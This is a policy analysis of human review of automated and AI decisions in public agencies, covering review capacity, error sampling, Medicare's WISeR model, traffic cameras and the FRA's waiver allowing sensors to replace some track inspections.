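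But the 90 percent of judges who did worse than the algorithm were also free to disagree with it. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled decision-makers and, where that fails, constraining the least skilled. An agency could let reviewers with a good record override the system on their own and require a second official to approve everyone else's overrides. In the example of 10,000 claims, suppose the second official blocks 49 of the 98 wrong reversals and mistakenly blocks 10 of the 100 right ones. Total errors would fall from 198 to 159, and the second official would have to read only the 198 reversed claims.

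## Whether human review slows the work, and which cases need it

A second official who reads only the 198 reversed claims does about 2 percent of the first reviewer's reading. Saini's claim that the human "will always be your limiting factor" is true if every case has to wait for a person. But an agency can choose which cases a person sees, and another step in the process is often slower than the reviewer.

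### How many cases a team can review

A team's capacity is

*cases per day* = *reviewers* × *working minutes per day* ÷ *minutes per case*.

Suppose ten caseworkers each have 360 minutes a day for casework, and a case takes 60 minutes. They finish 60 cases a day. The agency then buys software that reads the file and drafts a decision in seconds, which a caseworker reviews in ten minutes. The team can now finish 360 cases a day, six times as many. Better software can't raise that number while each review still takes ten minutes.

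Saini is right that a reviewer limits the gain, but a sixfold gain would still transform most agencies. In 2023, for example, FMCSA and the states carried out one investigation for every 64 active carriers. Six times as many would be one for about every 11.

To go beyond six times, the agency can shorten the review or send fewer cases to it. A one-minute review of every case and a ten-minute review of one case in ten both average one minute per case, which allows 3,600 cases a day. A reviewer with one minute can do little more than read the software's summary. Ten minutes is enough to open the records and find something the software didn't have, but the other nine cases get no human review.

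Staff may also do checks that nobody planned. According to MeriTalk, Anil "Neil" Chaudhry, DOT's senior adviser for AI, gave the example of finance staff who don't trust an AI output from the procurement office and redo the work. If the caseworkers reviewed every draft and then redid one case in five, the average time per case would rise from 10 minutes to 22, and the speedup would fall from sixfold to less than threefold.

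### Why waits lengthen before a team is full

Capacity shows how many cases a team can finish, but applicants care about how long they wait. Waits become long well before a team reaches its capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles cases that arrive at random and vary a lot in length. The average wait before a review starts is

*minutes per case* × *load* ÷ (1 − *load*),

where *load* is the share of working time the reviewer is busy. For a ten-minute review, the results are as follows.

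| Load | Average wait, in working minutes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 40 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 95% | 190 |
| 99% | 990 |

A reviewer who is busy 99 percent of the time instead of 90 percent handles a tenth more cases, but the wait becomes 11 times as long, or almost three working days. The reviewer can't use a quiet morning to work on cases that haven't arrived yet, and at 99 percent there is hardly any spare time to clear the backlog from a busy afternoon.

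Ten reviewers sharing a queue would keep people waiting less than this at the same load, but waits would still climb steeply as the load neared capacity. At 90 percent load, the team receives 324 cases a day. If one reviewer leaves, the other nine can handle exactly 324, which leaves no slack, so the backlog tends to keep growing. Cutting one post in ten can therefore lengthen waits by far more than 10 percent.

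If a reviewer at 99 percent load received 10 percent fewer cases, the average wait would fall from 990 minutes to about 82. An agency with a bad backlog may therefore need to take only a small share of cases away from its reviewers to shorten waits substantially.

### Other things that hold up a case

If a trucking company takes three weeks to upload its insurance certificate, removing a ten-minute review saves only ten minutes. An AI agent that asks for the certificate on the first day and sends reminders could save much more. Saini wants to give agents this task, which doesn't require removing the reviewer from the later stages.

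Old software slows staff too. An auditor who has to search several of FMCSA's 60 or so applications to check one company might gain more from the software merger FedScoop described than from an AI agent.

Computers can also pick targets faster than people can investigate them. FMCSA (2026) told a Senate committee chairman that it oversees more than 800,000 carriers. Suppose AI agents asked 100,000 of them for documents and 10 percent of the replies looked suspicious. That would create 10,000 possible investigations, while FMCSA and the states together completed 12,329 in 2023.

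Hurried decisions can create work later. Suppose a team spends ten minutes reviewing each of 1,000 cases, and 10 percent come back as appeals that take 30 minutes each. The total is 13,000 minutes. If the team cuts the review to five minutes and appeals rise to 30 percent, the total is 14,000 minutes. The agency would report that it had halved its review time even though its staff had more work overall.

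An agency can sometimes speed up the work and keep the reviewer. West Sussex County Council's *New AI technology trial aims to make West Sussex road inspections safer* describes a trial of cameras in eight inspection vehicles in southern England. Inspectors currently stop to photograph each pothole and write down the details. With the cameras, AI identifies defects from video and enters them in the council's records, and inspectors then check them. The council has no results yet, but it will measure whether inspectors cover more miles per shift, which is a better test than how quickly the software finds a pothole.

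### Choosing which cases to review

An agency that can't review everything needs a rule for spending the time it has. A simple one is to review a case when

*chance of an error* × *cost of the error* > *cost of the review*.

Suppose a ten-minute review costs $10 and the software is wrong in 2 percent of cases. If the software writes a letter asking a company for its insurance certificate, a mistake might waste $20 of the company's time. The expected loss is 40 cents, so the agency should send the letter without review. If it stops someone's benefit and a mistake costs $3,000, the expected loss is $60, and a review looks worthwhile.

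The rule assumes that the reviewer corrects every error and makes none. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the review saves $30 per case. If the reviewer also wrongly reverses 1 percent of the correct decisions, at $500 each, those reversals cost about $5 per case. The remaining $25 still exceeds the $10 cost of the review, but with a weaker reviewer or a more accurate system, the review could cost more than it saves.

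The cost of an error is the hardest number to choose. When an agency wrongly stops a benefit, it saves money while the claimant may lose a home, so an agency that counts only its own costs will review too few of these cases. Some losses are also hard to express in dollars.

In practice, agencies need something easier to apply than a separate calculation for each case. They can choose cases in several ways.

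| Basis for review | What people examine | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Cases where a mistake would do serious harm | Small mistakes repeated in thousands of routine cases |
| Confidence | Cases where the software's answer has a low confidence score | Wrong answers with a high score |
| Random sample | A small share of all cases | Most individual errors |
| Adverse outcome | Proposed refusals, fines and suspensions | Wrong approvals |

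Confidence scores can help reviewers find many more errors. Suppose software decides 10,000 cases. It gives 9,000 a high score and gets 90 of those wrong, and it gives the other 1,000 a low score and gets 150 wrong. Staff have time to review 1,000 cases. If they pick at random, they will see about 24 of the 240 errors. If they review the low-scoring cases, they will see 150. But they will never see the other 90, and if a software update makes the scores less reliable, they may not find out. Using 100 of the 1,000 reviews for a random sample of all cases would reduce that risk while catching only slightly fewer errors.

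A random sample mainly shows how well the system works. Suppose an agency checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049). The agency can therefore be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 percent.

An agency that finds no errors in a sample of decisions can't conclude that the error rate is zero. Even if the sample rules out rates above 1 percent, a system with a rate just under that would make almost 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 cases. If the people who checked the sample would notice only half of the errors, the agency can rule out only rates above about 2 percent.

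The sample provides very little information about small groups. If 3 percent of applicants are grandparents applying for a child, the sample will include about nine of them. Even if all nine decisions are correct, the error rate in that group could plausibly be as high as 28 percent. The sample also covers only the period it came from, so it does not show that next month's software will be accurate.

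### Canadian visas

Canada's immigration department uses software to sort visa applications. The software can automatically approve an applicant's eligibility in routine cases, but only an officer can refuse an application. An officer also decides separately whether the applicant is admissible, for example by considering a criminal record.

Under this arrangement, officers focus their time on the people who might be refused. The gain in speed is limited because an officer still handles part of every application. Suppose checking eligibility takes 15 minutes and checking admissibility takes five. If the software approves the eligibility of 40 percent of applicants, the average officer time per application falls from 20 minutes to 14, and the same officers can process about 1.4 times as many applications. Even if the software approved everyone's eligibility, they could process only four times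 as many as before.

The software never refuses anyone, but its mistakes can still harm applicants. People outside the routine group wait for an officer, so if the software wrongly excludes applicants of one nationality from that group more often, they will wait longer. An officer may also read a file more suspiciously knowing that the software didn't approve it. The department could check for this by sending officers some routine applications without telling them how the software had sorted them. That would also show how many of the automatic approvals an officer would have refused.

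### Medicare's WISeR model

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs Medicare, began a larger test of the same idea in January 2026. Its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model covers 13 services, including spinal injections for pain, in six states. In each state, a private company uses AI to review doctors' requests for approval before treatment. About 1.1 million people nationwide received at least one of these services in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, which cites the health policy organisation KFF.

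Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company can approve a request that meets Medicare's criteria. Before refusing one, the company must have a clinician review it and confirm that it doesn't meet the criteria. The company can also refuse a request that contains technical errors, and it can dismiss one with an invalid patient number without anyone considering the medical need. Doctors may skip the request and treat the patient, but Medicare then holds the claim until the company has reviewed it.

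Jeremy Friese, who runs the company that handles Oklahoma, said there is an "immediate yes" in 88 percent of cases where the clinical data support approval, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. The share of all requests approved immediately is smaller, because the data don't support every request. In Texas, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports that doctors got approval on the first try for an estimated 62 percent of requests. If both figures applied to one company, about 55 percent of requests would pass immediately and 45 percent would need more work. Clinicians could then handle a little over twice as many requests as if they reviewed them all.

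CMS expects a decision within three days, or two in urgent cases, but in practice the delays were much longer. EFF, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, says the released files include a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. CMS required a corrective plan from Virtix, the company for Washington State, because it had missed the 72-hour limit. *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a note by the law firm Parker Poe, says the finding concerned timeliness, not the AI's accuracy.

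The records point to causes of delay other than the clinicians. EFF found that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. If clinicians spent six hours a day on reviews, at ten minutes per refusal, about nine of them could have reviewed 20,000 refusals in that time. At half an hour per refusal, it would have taken about 27. A federal programme could manage that many, although hiring specialists takes time.

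Other parts of the process were slow regardless of what the clinicians did. A doctor needs a tracking number to bill Medicare for an approved treatment. CMS warns that creating the number can take 24 to 36 hours, up to half of the three-day limit, because its claims system works in batches. One doctor told the Ohio company that some cases had waited more than six weeks for a number. If the company needs medical records for a claim it is holding, the doctor has 45 days to send them, and the three-day limit starts only when everything has arrived. CBS News quotes an Oklahoma radiologist who saw payment delays of six to eight weeks, when claims without problems should take 15 days.

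The Ohio company, Innovaccer, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. EFF reports that Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If it did, those approvals involved no reviewer. Yet Ohio doctors complained in March of long waits and patients in pain. It is unclear from the records how long any automatic approvals lasted, so some of the delayed requests may have gone to a clinician.

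In June, members of Congress asked CMS for two figures that would help settle the question: the time from a doctor's submission to the company's decision, and the time from that decision to the tracking number (Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene, 2026). The first figure would still combine the clinician's work with the time the file spent waiting for a clinician. CMS would need to separate the two to find out whether hiring clinicians would help.

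Clinician review also hasn't stopped complaints about wrong refusals. The Oklahoma radiologist said he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, and the company still refused the surgery because of numbness. An Arizona doctor got a refusal about the patient's mid-back when the injection was for the neck. Doctors suspect AI errors, while Friese said he hadn't heard of any "hallucinations" (false statements that an AI system makes up). The clinicians either missed these mistakes or made them. These individual complaints don't give an error rate.

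The companies also have a financial reason to refuse requests. CMS pays them for refusals that nobody overturns on resubmission or appeal, and EFF found that poor quality scores cut these payments by only 5 to 10 percent. Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. That doesn't prove the refusals were wrong, but a clinician who works for the company is a weaker safeguard than an independent one.

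HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared the six states with the rest of the country. Use of spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 percent and use of the other services by 19.5 percent. Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS could find out more by having independent clinicians examine random samples of refusals and approvals. It would also have to look at patients whose doctors never requested authorization, because some of the fall may come from doctors who gave up on the process.

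### Traffic cameras in Queensland and New York

Traffic cameras produce far more cases than WISeR, and people can judge each one quickly. In Queensland, Australia, cameras photograph drivers, and AI searches the photos for people holding a phone or not wearing a seatbelt. A person at the company that runs the cameras checks each photo the AI flags. Two people at the state's revenue office then review each potential offence before anyone gets a fine. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the numbers for 2024.

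| Stage | Number | Share sent to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews at the company | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Reviews at the revenue office | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | |

People could not have looked at all 208.4 million assessments. At five seconds each, that would take about 290,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for more than 190 people. The AI makes the programme possible by discarding nearly all of them. At the same speed, the company's staff could get through 2.7 million in 3,750 hours, or a year's work for two or three people.

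Yet there were about 24 flagged assessments for every fine. If the flags had triggered fines directly, the state would have issued millions of fines for flags that its reviewers rejected. The ratio overstates how badly the AI would do alone, because the programme deliberately sends many doubtful photos to people while the AI improves, and because one photo can produce more than one assessment. An agency that planned to remove the reviewers would set a stricter threshold, and would then miss more offences.

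The last stage seems worth the time it takes. The revenue office rejected about 23,000 of the cases that a person at the company had already passed, or one in six of them. If each of the office's two reviewers spent a minute per case, they did 12 minutes of work for each fine avoided. Contesting a wrong fine in court would take everyone involved much longer.

These figures don't show how many offences the AI missed among the photos it discarded. Queensland's transport department does weekly audits that compare the AI's results with human assessments, which could reveal missed offences if the audits include enough discarded photos. Although the department had several layers of case review, the Queensland Audit Office found that the department had not done the full ethical risk assessment that state policy requires.

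New York's buses carry AI cameras to detect vehicles blocking bus lanes. In 2024 the cameras wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of these vehicles were in legal parking spots. Most of the other tickets, about 3,000, went out during a 60-day period when drivers should have received only warnings, according to OPB's *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* (2025). The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the buses, cancelled the tickets and refunded the fines.

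The MTA tells drivers in a leaflet that a city employee reviews each violation before the city issues it. The city's transport department told NBC New York the same about all its automated cameras, which produce more than 40,000 violations a day. The department wouldn't say how many people review violations or how they missed the errors. At 30 seconds each, 40,000 reviews would take 56 people six hours.

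Time pressure may explain some of the missed parking errors. One driver's ticket included a photo of his car in a legal spot, which a reviewer who knew the parking rules could have recognized. A reviewer can't identify tickets from the 60-day warning period by the photo alone, because a car in a bus lane looks the same before and after the period ends. A reviewer who checks only whether the car is in the lane will approve these tickets. A line of code that blocks fines on a route until its warning period ends would prevent them.

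Hayden AI, which supplies the cameras, told OPB that the errors had "nothing to do with the AI" and were a configuration issue. The cause made no difference to the drivers. But if the company is right, neither testing how well the AI recognises cars nor reviewing its low-confidence cases would have found the fault.

A random sample of all the city's violations might also have missed the fault. If the fault had produced 100 of the 40,000 violations on a given day, a sample of 300 would have included none of them almost half the time. Checking a few tickets from each newly activated route would have worked much better, because every fine on a route still in its warning period was wrong. Agencies should concentrate their sampling on recent changes, such as new routes, rules or software versions.

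Rutgers' *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions* describes a case similar to New York's, in which a transit agency in Alameda, California, sent $110 tickets to some legally parked drivers and said its staff reviewed the cases.

### Comparing AI and staff work without labels

Before an agency uses AI work without review, it needs evidence that the work is good enough. Chaudhry described a "double-blind approach" in which reviewers compare work by staff and by AI without knowing which is which. Once reviewers can't tell the two apart, he said, "you can actually scale that piece up, and you don't need to tweak it", according to MeriTalk.

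It is a good idea to hide from reviewers which work was done by AI. Reviewers who dislike AI might mark its work down, and others might trust it too much. A blind comparison removes both effects, and it may persuade sceptical staff to stop redoing AI work that was fine.

But being unable to tell two pieces of work apart doesn't show that either is correct. If staff get 20 percent of cases wrong because they misread a rule, an AI trained on their old decisions will make the same mistake in the same style and pass the test. A language model can also write a convincing audit report containing a wrong figure that a reviewer won't notice without opening the records.

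The test can also reject good work. If the AI cites every relevant record and staff usually cite two, reviewers will quickly learn to recognise the AI's reports, even if those reports are more accurate. The AI can pass a small test by luck. Reviewers who can identify the source about 70 percent of the time might still get only 10 out of 20 reports right, which is the result expected from guessing.

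DOT could keep the blind comparison but instead ask reviewers whether each answer is right, using cases whose correct answers investigators have already established. Suppose staff are right in 170 of 200 cases and the AI in 180. The AI then has the better record, even if every reviewer could tell which reports it wrote. The department should also look at which cases each got wrong. If the AI's 20 errors would all close sound businesses and the staff's 30 would only delay a letter, the AI could still handle letters without review, but a person would need to review its decisions to close a business.

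## What changes when sensors replace some human track inspections

The disagreement on US railways is about how to collect facts, whereas an official who reviews a decision to close a business works from records that somebody else collected. Sensors on trains can measure some of what track inspectors look for. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the part of DOT that regulates rail safety, decided that railroads running these sensors every month could halve the visual inspections on their busier lines.

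Railroads inspect their own track, whereas state officers do most truck inspections. FRA sets the minimum inspection requirements and audits the results, partly with its own survey cars. It therefore decides how much of a railroad's inspection work people must do, and it needs a way to find out if it has set that amount too low.

### What the sensors measure and what inspectors see

The sensors measure *track geometry*, the position of the rails. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), a proposed rule, lists the main components as gauge (the distance between the two rails), alignment (how straight they are), crosslevel (the difference in their height) and profile (how level they are). The sensors also measure warp, a change in crosslevel over a short stretch of track.

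A railroad can mount the equipment on a boxcar or locomotive in an ordinary train, and onboard computers report where the track is outside federal limits. Comparing a measurement with a fixed limit doesn't require AI. Railroads also use cameras and machine learning to examine other parts of the track, but *Automated Track Inspection Technologies*, the Federal Railroad Administration's 2023 report to Congress, found that these newer systems had not proved as accurate or reliable as visual inspection. Current image-recognition models may do better, but the 2025 decision relies only on track geometry.

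Sensors are clearly better than people at measuring track geometry. They measure gauge to within 0.04 inches, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Automatic Track Geometry Measurement System Technology Test Programs* (2021). An inspector on foot with good hand tools will probably measure it only to within an eighth of an inch, and one riding along the track can easily see only the larger deviations.

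Sensors on a train can also measure track under the train's weight, an advantage that the Association of American Railroads' *ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) emphasises. A weak spot may look level until a locomotive pushes it down. Yet the association, which represents the big freight railroads, also asked FRA to accept measurements from light road vehicles fitted with rail wheels. FRA kept its existing standard, which requires measurement close to a wheel carrying at least 10,000 pounds unless the agency approves an alternative.

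Inspectors look for much more than geometry. According to Counsel Stack, the federal track standards have separate rules for ballast (the stone bed under the track), ties, defective rails, joints, fastenings and switches. Inspectors also check drainage and vegetation. Tony Cardwell, president of the union that represents them, called the technology "a glorified tape measure", according to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*. The union says a person can spot several small defects that together might derail a train, while a machine might not register a problem.

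The two lists overlap somewhat. The Association of American Railroads' *How Autonomous Track Inspection Improves Freight Rail Safety* argues that defects in ballast, ties and spikes typically show up in the track geometry too, but acknowledges that people are best at judging vegetation and switches. Ties that have lost their grip, for example, let the rails spread apart. But a sensor detects this only once the rails have moved, and an inspector might see the bad ties before then.

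How long a defect goes undetected also depends on how often the track is inspected. If defects appear at random and an inspector always notices them, the average delay is half the time between visits, or about 1.75 days with two inspections a week, 3.5 days with one, and more than 7 days with two a month. If the inspector notices a defect only half of the time, each of these delays triples. A geometry defect too small to see goes undetected for an average of about 15 days with monthly sensor runs, or about 60 days with three a year. Replacing some visual inspections with frequent sensor runs therefore finds small geometry defects sooner and most other defects later.

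### From the first tests to the failure to agree

Federal rules require two visual inspections a week on faster track, and on slower track that carries regular passenger trains or heavy traffic. Most other main track needs one a week. Railroads can run sensors as often as they like, but they need FRA's approval to do fewer visual inspections.

Three commuter railroads had long had approval, the oldest dating from 1974, to do one visual inspection a week if they also ran a staffed geometry car every quarter. In September 2018, BNSF Railway became the first big freight railroad to get approval, for a test on 1,348 miles of track in and around Wyoming's coal region. *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* (Stephens, 2024) reports that some segments went down to two visual inspections a month. FRA then approved tests at five other large railroads. In each test,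 the railroad would run the sensors more and inspect by eye less in phases, provided it met safety targets before each step. FRA did not ask for public comment before approving the tests.

In July 2020, while its test was still running, BNSF asked FRA to let it use the new schedule across its whole network. In January 2021, FRA granted a waiver, an exemption from the usual rule, for only the test territory and the line from Chicago to Los Angeles. In 2022, FRA refused to add the line from Chicago to Seattle, saying that an advisory committee of railroads, unions and suppliers was already working on a recommendation for the whole industry.

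The committee's working group met 11 times and gave up in October 2023 without a consensus. FRA formally closed the task in March 2024. That June, a federal appeals court rejected all of FRA's reasons for refusing to let BNSF expand its programme and ordered the agency to allow it.

In October 2024, FRA proposed a rule that would have kept every visual inspection and required sensor runs at least three times a year on most important lines. It wrote that the sensors were "not a substitute" for visual inspection, but fourteen months later it allowed them to replace some visual inspections.

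### What the railroads asked for and what FRA granted

The railroads made their request in April 2025. Gordon (2025), the association's lawyer, argued in a letter, *TGMS Waiver Petition*, that fewer visual inspections would reduce injuries to inspectors and free up track for trains. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December.

| | Requested in April 2025 | Granted in December 2025 |
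|---|---|---|
| Sensor runs | Once a month | Once a month |
| Visual inspections | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Riding over or walking each main track | Once a month | Once every two weeks, as before |
| Limit on geometry defects | 4.0 per 100 miles tested | 2.0 per 100 miles tested |
| Limit on serious geometry defects | 0.2 per 100 miles tested | 0.1 per 100 miles tested |
| Deadline for ordinary defects | 72 hours | 24 hours |
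| Deadline for serious defects | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Return to normal inspections | After two months over a limit | From the next inspection week |
| Length of waiver | At least five years | Five years |

A serious defect here is one that forces the railroad to lower the track's speed class by at least two levels. The railroad must make the track safe by the deadline, for example by slowing the trains on it.

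The new deadlines are tighter, but they also start later. The railroads' 72 hours would have begun when the sensors took the measurement, while FRA's 24 hours begin once a qualified employee has reviewed and validated the data. Railroads must do this review "promptly", but if it took two days, an ordinary defect could still wait 72 hours after the measurement. FRA's 2024 proposal allowed one hour after the sensors passed the defect, and the agency estimated that railroads would have to hire 94 more maintenance workers to meet that deadline.

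FRA received 34 public comments, with concerns mostly about the number of visual inspections and the repair deadlines, and it changed both. Green recommends this procedure for federal agencies, and here it at least coincided with stricter terms, although FRA declined to hold a public hearing.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) describes "only minor changes" to the railroads' other inspection work. That understates the decision, since going from two visual inspections a week to one is a large change for inspectors and gives them half as many chances to find defects the sensors can't detect.

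A trained employee must still review all the sensor data and may reject an erroneous reading, such as a false spike in gauge where one rail crosses another. Someone must then go out and measure every remaining defect. These checks cover only the defects that the sensors detect. If the sensors miss one, nobody will see it until the next visual inspection.

### The 90 percent fall in geometry defects

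The railroads' main evidence is a fall in geometry defects. Ted Greener, a spokesman for the association, said automated inspection had reduced them by 90 percent "in some cases", according to a column in FreightWaves. Gordon reports a similar fall of 92 percent on track in the test programmes and waivers, from 3.08 defects per 100 miles before they began to 0.24 over the life of the programmes.

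The fall is probably real, but a railroad could produce it by testing more often, even if its track deteriorated as fast as before. Suppose 100 miles of track develops 12 geometry defects a year, and the railroad repairs each one as soon as the sensors find it. With one run a year, the sensors find 12 defects in 100 miles of testing. With monthly runs, they find 12 defects in 1,200 miles, or 1 per 100 miles, which is also a fall of 92 percent.

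Trains would be much safer because the average defect would last two weeks instead of six months. But the whole gain would come from testing and repairing more often, so the railroad would get the same gain even if it kept every visual inspection.

The test track was also better than average. Before the programmes, the industry found 5.91 defects per 100 miles across the network, nearly twice the figure for the test track. Railroads extending the programme to worse lines may get a different result.

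No one seriously disputes that sensors find more geometry defects than human inspectors do. BNSF told FRA that its inspectors found 4,796 over 39.2 million miles, and that its geometry cars found 64,657 over 97 percent fewer miles. That is about 450 times as many per mile. The union agreed that the cars found more, but argued that this did not justify reducing human inspections, because they cover a wider range of problems.

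### The union's 26 percent

The Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division says that only 26 percent of all track-related defects "can be detected" by automated inspection and that only a person can find the other 74 percent. Further down the same web page, the union says that 74 percent of the defects *identified by human inspectors* are of kinds the sensors aren't designed to detect. The second figure excludes defects the machines found, so both figures can be right only if the machines found the same mix of defects as the inspectors.

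Both versions count defects rather than types of defect, and the page doesn't show how either was calculated. A count of types would give a very different number. In a letter opposing the railroads' request, two members of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2025) wrote that the sensors can identify one type of defect and a human inspector can identify 17 others. By that count, the sensors can identify less than 6 percent of the types.

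The union's own summary of railroad data doesn't produce 26 percent either. According to the summary, BNSF's inspectors found 7,142 defects in the records submitted before the new waiver took effect, and 156 of them concerned geometry. At Union Pacific, another large freight railroad, 16 of 645 defects did. At both railroads, about 98 percent of the defects inspectors found did not concern geometry.

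The 26 percent figure is therefore unreliable, and the word "only" is too strong, because some bad ties and ballast show up in the geometry measurements. The union is still right that most recorded defects are of kinds the sensors don't measure. FRA similarly told Congress in 2023 that no combination of available technologies could detect every defect its standards cover.

But a share of defects doesn't measure danger, because a clogged drain and a broken rail each count as one defect. The largest and mid-sized railroads also reported $191.6 million in damage from accidents caused by track geometry between 2014 and 2023. To compare the two methods fairly, FRA would need to know how many derailments each could prevent, and neither side has published that.

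### What the tests could not show

The appeals court in BNSF's case identified the comparison that matters, which is between track that gets frequent sensor runs with full visual inspections and track that gets the same sensor runs with fewer visual inspections. If FRA made this comparison, any difference in safety would come from the reduction in visual inspections.

Much of the test data can't show what happens when sensors replace human inspections, because FRA says several of the railroads never reduced visual inspections below the required minimum. CSX, for example, ran its test for 32 months without trying to go below two visual inspections a week. Its results may still show that more sensor runs help. FRA concluded only that the tests had shown potential safety benefits from using the sensors.

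Gordon claims the programmes with less than one visual inspection a week "demonstrated that safety is not compromised". FRA was more cautious and chose one inspection a week because that was the most common reduced schedule in the tests. It said it wanted to see that schedule used widely before allowing further cuts.

The railroads' best evidence is that no derailment related to track geometry had occurred on any of the test territories by November 2021. This is encouraging, but the sensors would be expected to prevent derailments of that kind. Reducing visual inspections would be more likely to cause derailments from broken rails, failed joints or washed-out ballast.

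Reportable derailments caused by track fell from 4,780 in 1978 to 382 in 2020. The association says track-caused accidents reached a record low in 2025, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included in transportation*. But railroads were using both sensors and human inspectors during those years, and except on the test and waiver lines they still had to do the full number of visual inspections. The national figures therefore can't settle whether sensors can replace some of those inspections, and they are at least as good an argument for keeping both methods as for cutting visual inspections.

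Even the new waiver may not quickly show whether fewer inspections lead to more derailments. FRA plans to consider after the first year whether to allow further cuts. Suppose the lines involved would normally have 20 track-caused derailments a year, and fewer inspections raised that to 24. The annual total would vary by four or five by chance alone, so one year's total could not reveal the increase.

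The railroads also choose which lines to include, and must compare each line's condition with what it was before the waiver. A hard winter or a large repair programme could change the result. FRA would learn more if it randomly assigned similar lines to either one or two inspections a week. It could also measure how serious the visible defects were when inspectors found them, and estimate how long they had been there.

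### What sends the inspectors back

If a railroad exceeds either defect limit, it must return to the normal inspection schedule the next week and stay on it until it is back within both limits. The limits are fairly strict. The Federal Railroad Administration (2024) reports that its survey cars found 8,452 geometry exceptions in 188,146 miles during the first 11 months of 2024, or about 4.5 per 100 miles. The railroads' proposed limit of 4.0 is slightly below that rate, and 2.0 is less than half of it. The comparison is rough because the survey cars may count defects differently.

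This automatic check covers only geometry. The waiver's critics fear most that fewer visual inspections would leave more cracked joints and loose fastenings in the track. If that happened, the number of geometry defects might not change, and the railroad could continue with one inspection a week.

BNSF's 2021 waiver also included a measure of defects found by eye. Under the new waiver, railroads must report those defects every month, but no number of them automatically triggers a return to normal inspections. A simple limit would not work well, because inspectors who go out less often may find fewer defects even as the track gets worse.

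FRA has other ways to notice a problem. Railroads must report every derailment on these lines within 24 hours, even if the damage is below the usual reporting threshold. FRA can pause the waiver for any railroad, for example if FRA inspectors' findings differ greatly from the railroad's. But these checks depend on FRA acting, and a derailment report comes after the failure that an inspection should have prevented.

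Averages can also hide a bad stretch of track. Each railroad proposes how to group its lines, and the limits apply to the group as a whole. If a railroad tests the same number of miles on each of ten lines, and nine have 1 defect per 100 miles while the tenth has 10, the average is 1.9 and the group passes. FRA asks railroads to consider traffic and operating conditions when they form groups, and does not let them change the groups for a year.

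The limits encourage railroads to repair track, but also to make the numbers look better. A defect doesn't count against a limit if a temporary speed restriction already allows for it, so FRA specifically warns railroads not to impose a restriction just before a sensor run and lift it afterwards without doing any work. FRA can ask for maintenance records and run its own cars over the same track, which should make cheating harder.

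### The first months of 2026

Union Pacific began using the waiver on about 2,200 miles of track on 29 March 2026. BNSF followed on the southern part of its network on 5 April and planned to add the northern part on 5 July, for almost 24,000 miles in total. CSX planned to start on 1 July with more than 4,500 miles. BMWED estimates that the waiver would then cover nearly a third of the largest US railroads' track. It also says it has confirmed that Union Pacific and BNSF cut visual inspections to one a week where the waiver had taken effect.

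The union has published totals from the railroads' reports.

| Railroad and period | Defects found by inspectors | Defects found by sensors |
|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before the new waiver | 7,142 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before the waiver | 645 | 35 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | About 610 | 90 |

BMWED presents these totals as evidence against the sensors, since inspectors at BNSF South found more than 16 defects for every one the sensors found. The ratio is that high mainly because most defects don't involve geometry. In BNSF records from before the new waiver, the sensors found 719 geometry defects and inspectors found 156.

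The union's figures from the same BNSF records show that inspectors found at least 42 serious geometry defects and the sensors found 10, which is harder for the railroads to explain. Perhaps the defects developed between sensor runs, or were on crossover tracks that the sensors don't have to cover. Even so, visual inspections were catching serious defects of the kind the sensors are supposed to be best at finding. FRA should find out why before it allows fewer visual inspections.

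The totals also don't show whether the railroads stayed within their limits, because they don't include the number of miles tested in each group. If Union Pacific's sensors had covered its 2,200 miles once, 90 defects would be about 4.1 per 100 miles, about twice the 2.0 that FRA allows. To average 2.0, the railroad would have had to test 4,500 miles, or just over two runs on each line. Some of the 90 may also be repeat detections that don't count separately.

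BMWED complains that the railroads submitted summaries instead of the underlying measurements, that no Union Pacific group had complete sensor coverage in the month before the waiver, and that both railroads had gaps in coverage after they started. The first complaint is debatable, because FRA asked for "all TGMS inspection records", which may not mean every raw measurement. The gaps in coverage are more serious, because a line could miss a sensor run and then a human inspection as well. FRA requires railroads to report each gap.

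A comparison over time may be especially difficult at BNSF. The railroad sought to extend its earlier waiver on three territories, according to a November notice (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025). Some of those lines had been on reduced inspections for years, so they have no recent period of normal inspections to compare with.

FRA also wants evidence of the other benefits the railroads promised, including fewer injuries to inspectors, but a railroad can use the waiver without collecting it. A fall in injuries to train crews would not count as evidence. The proposed Secure Tracks Act would write the twice-weekly inspections into law.

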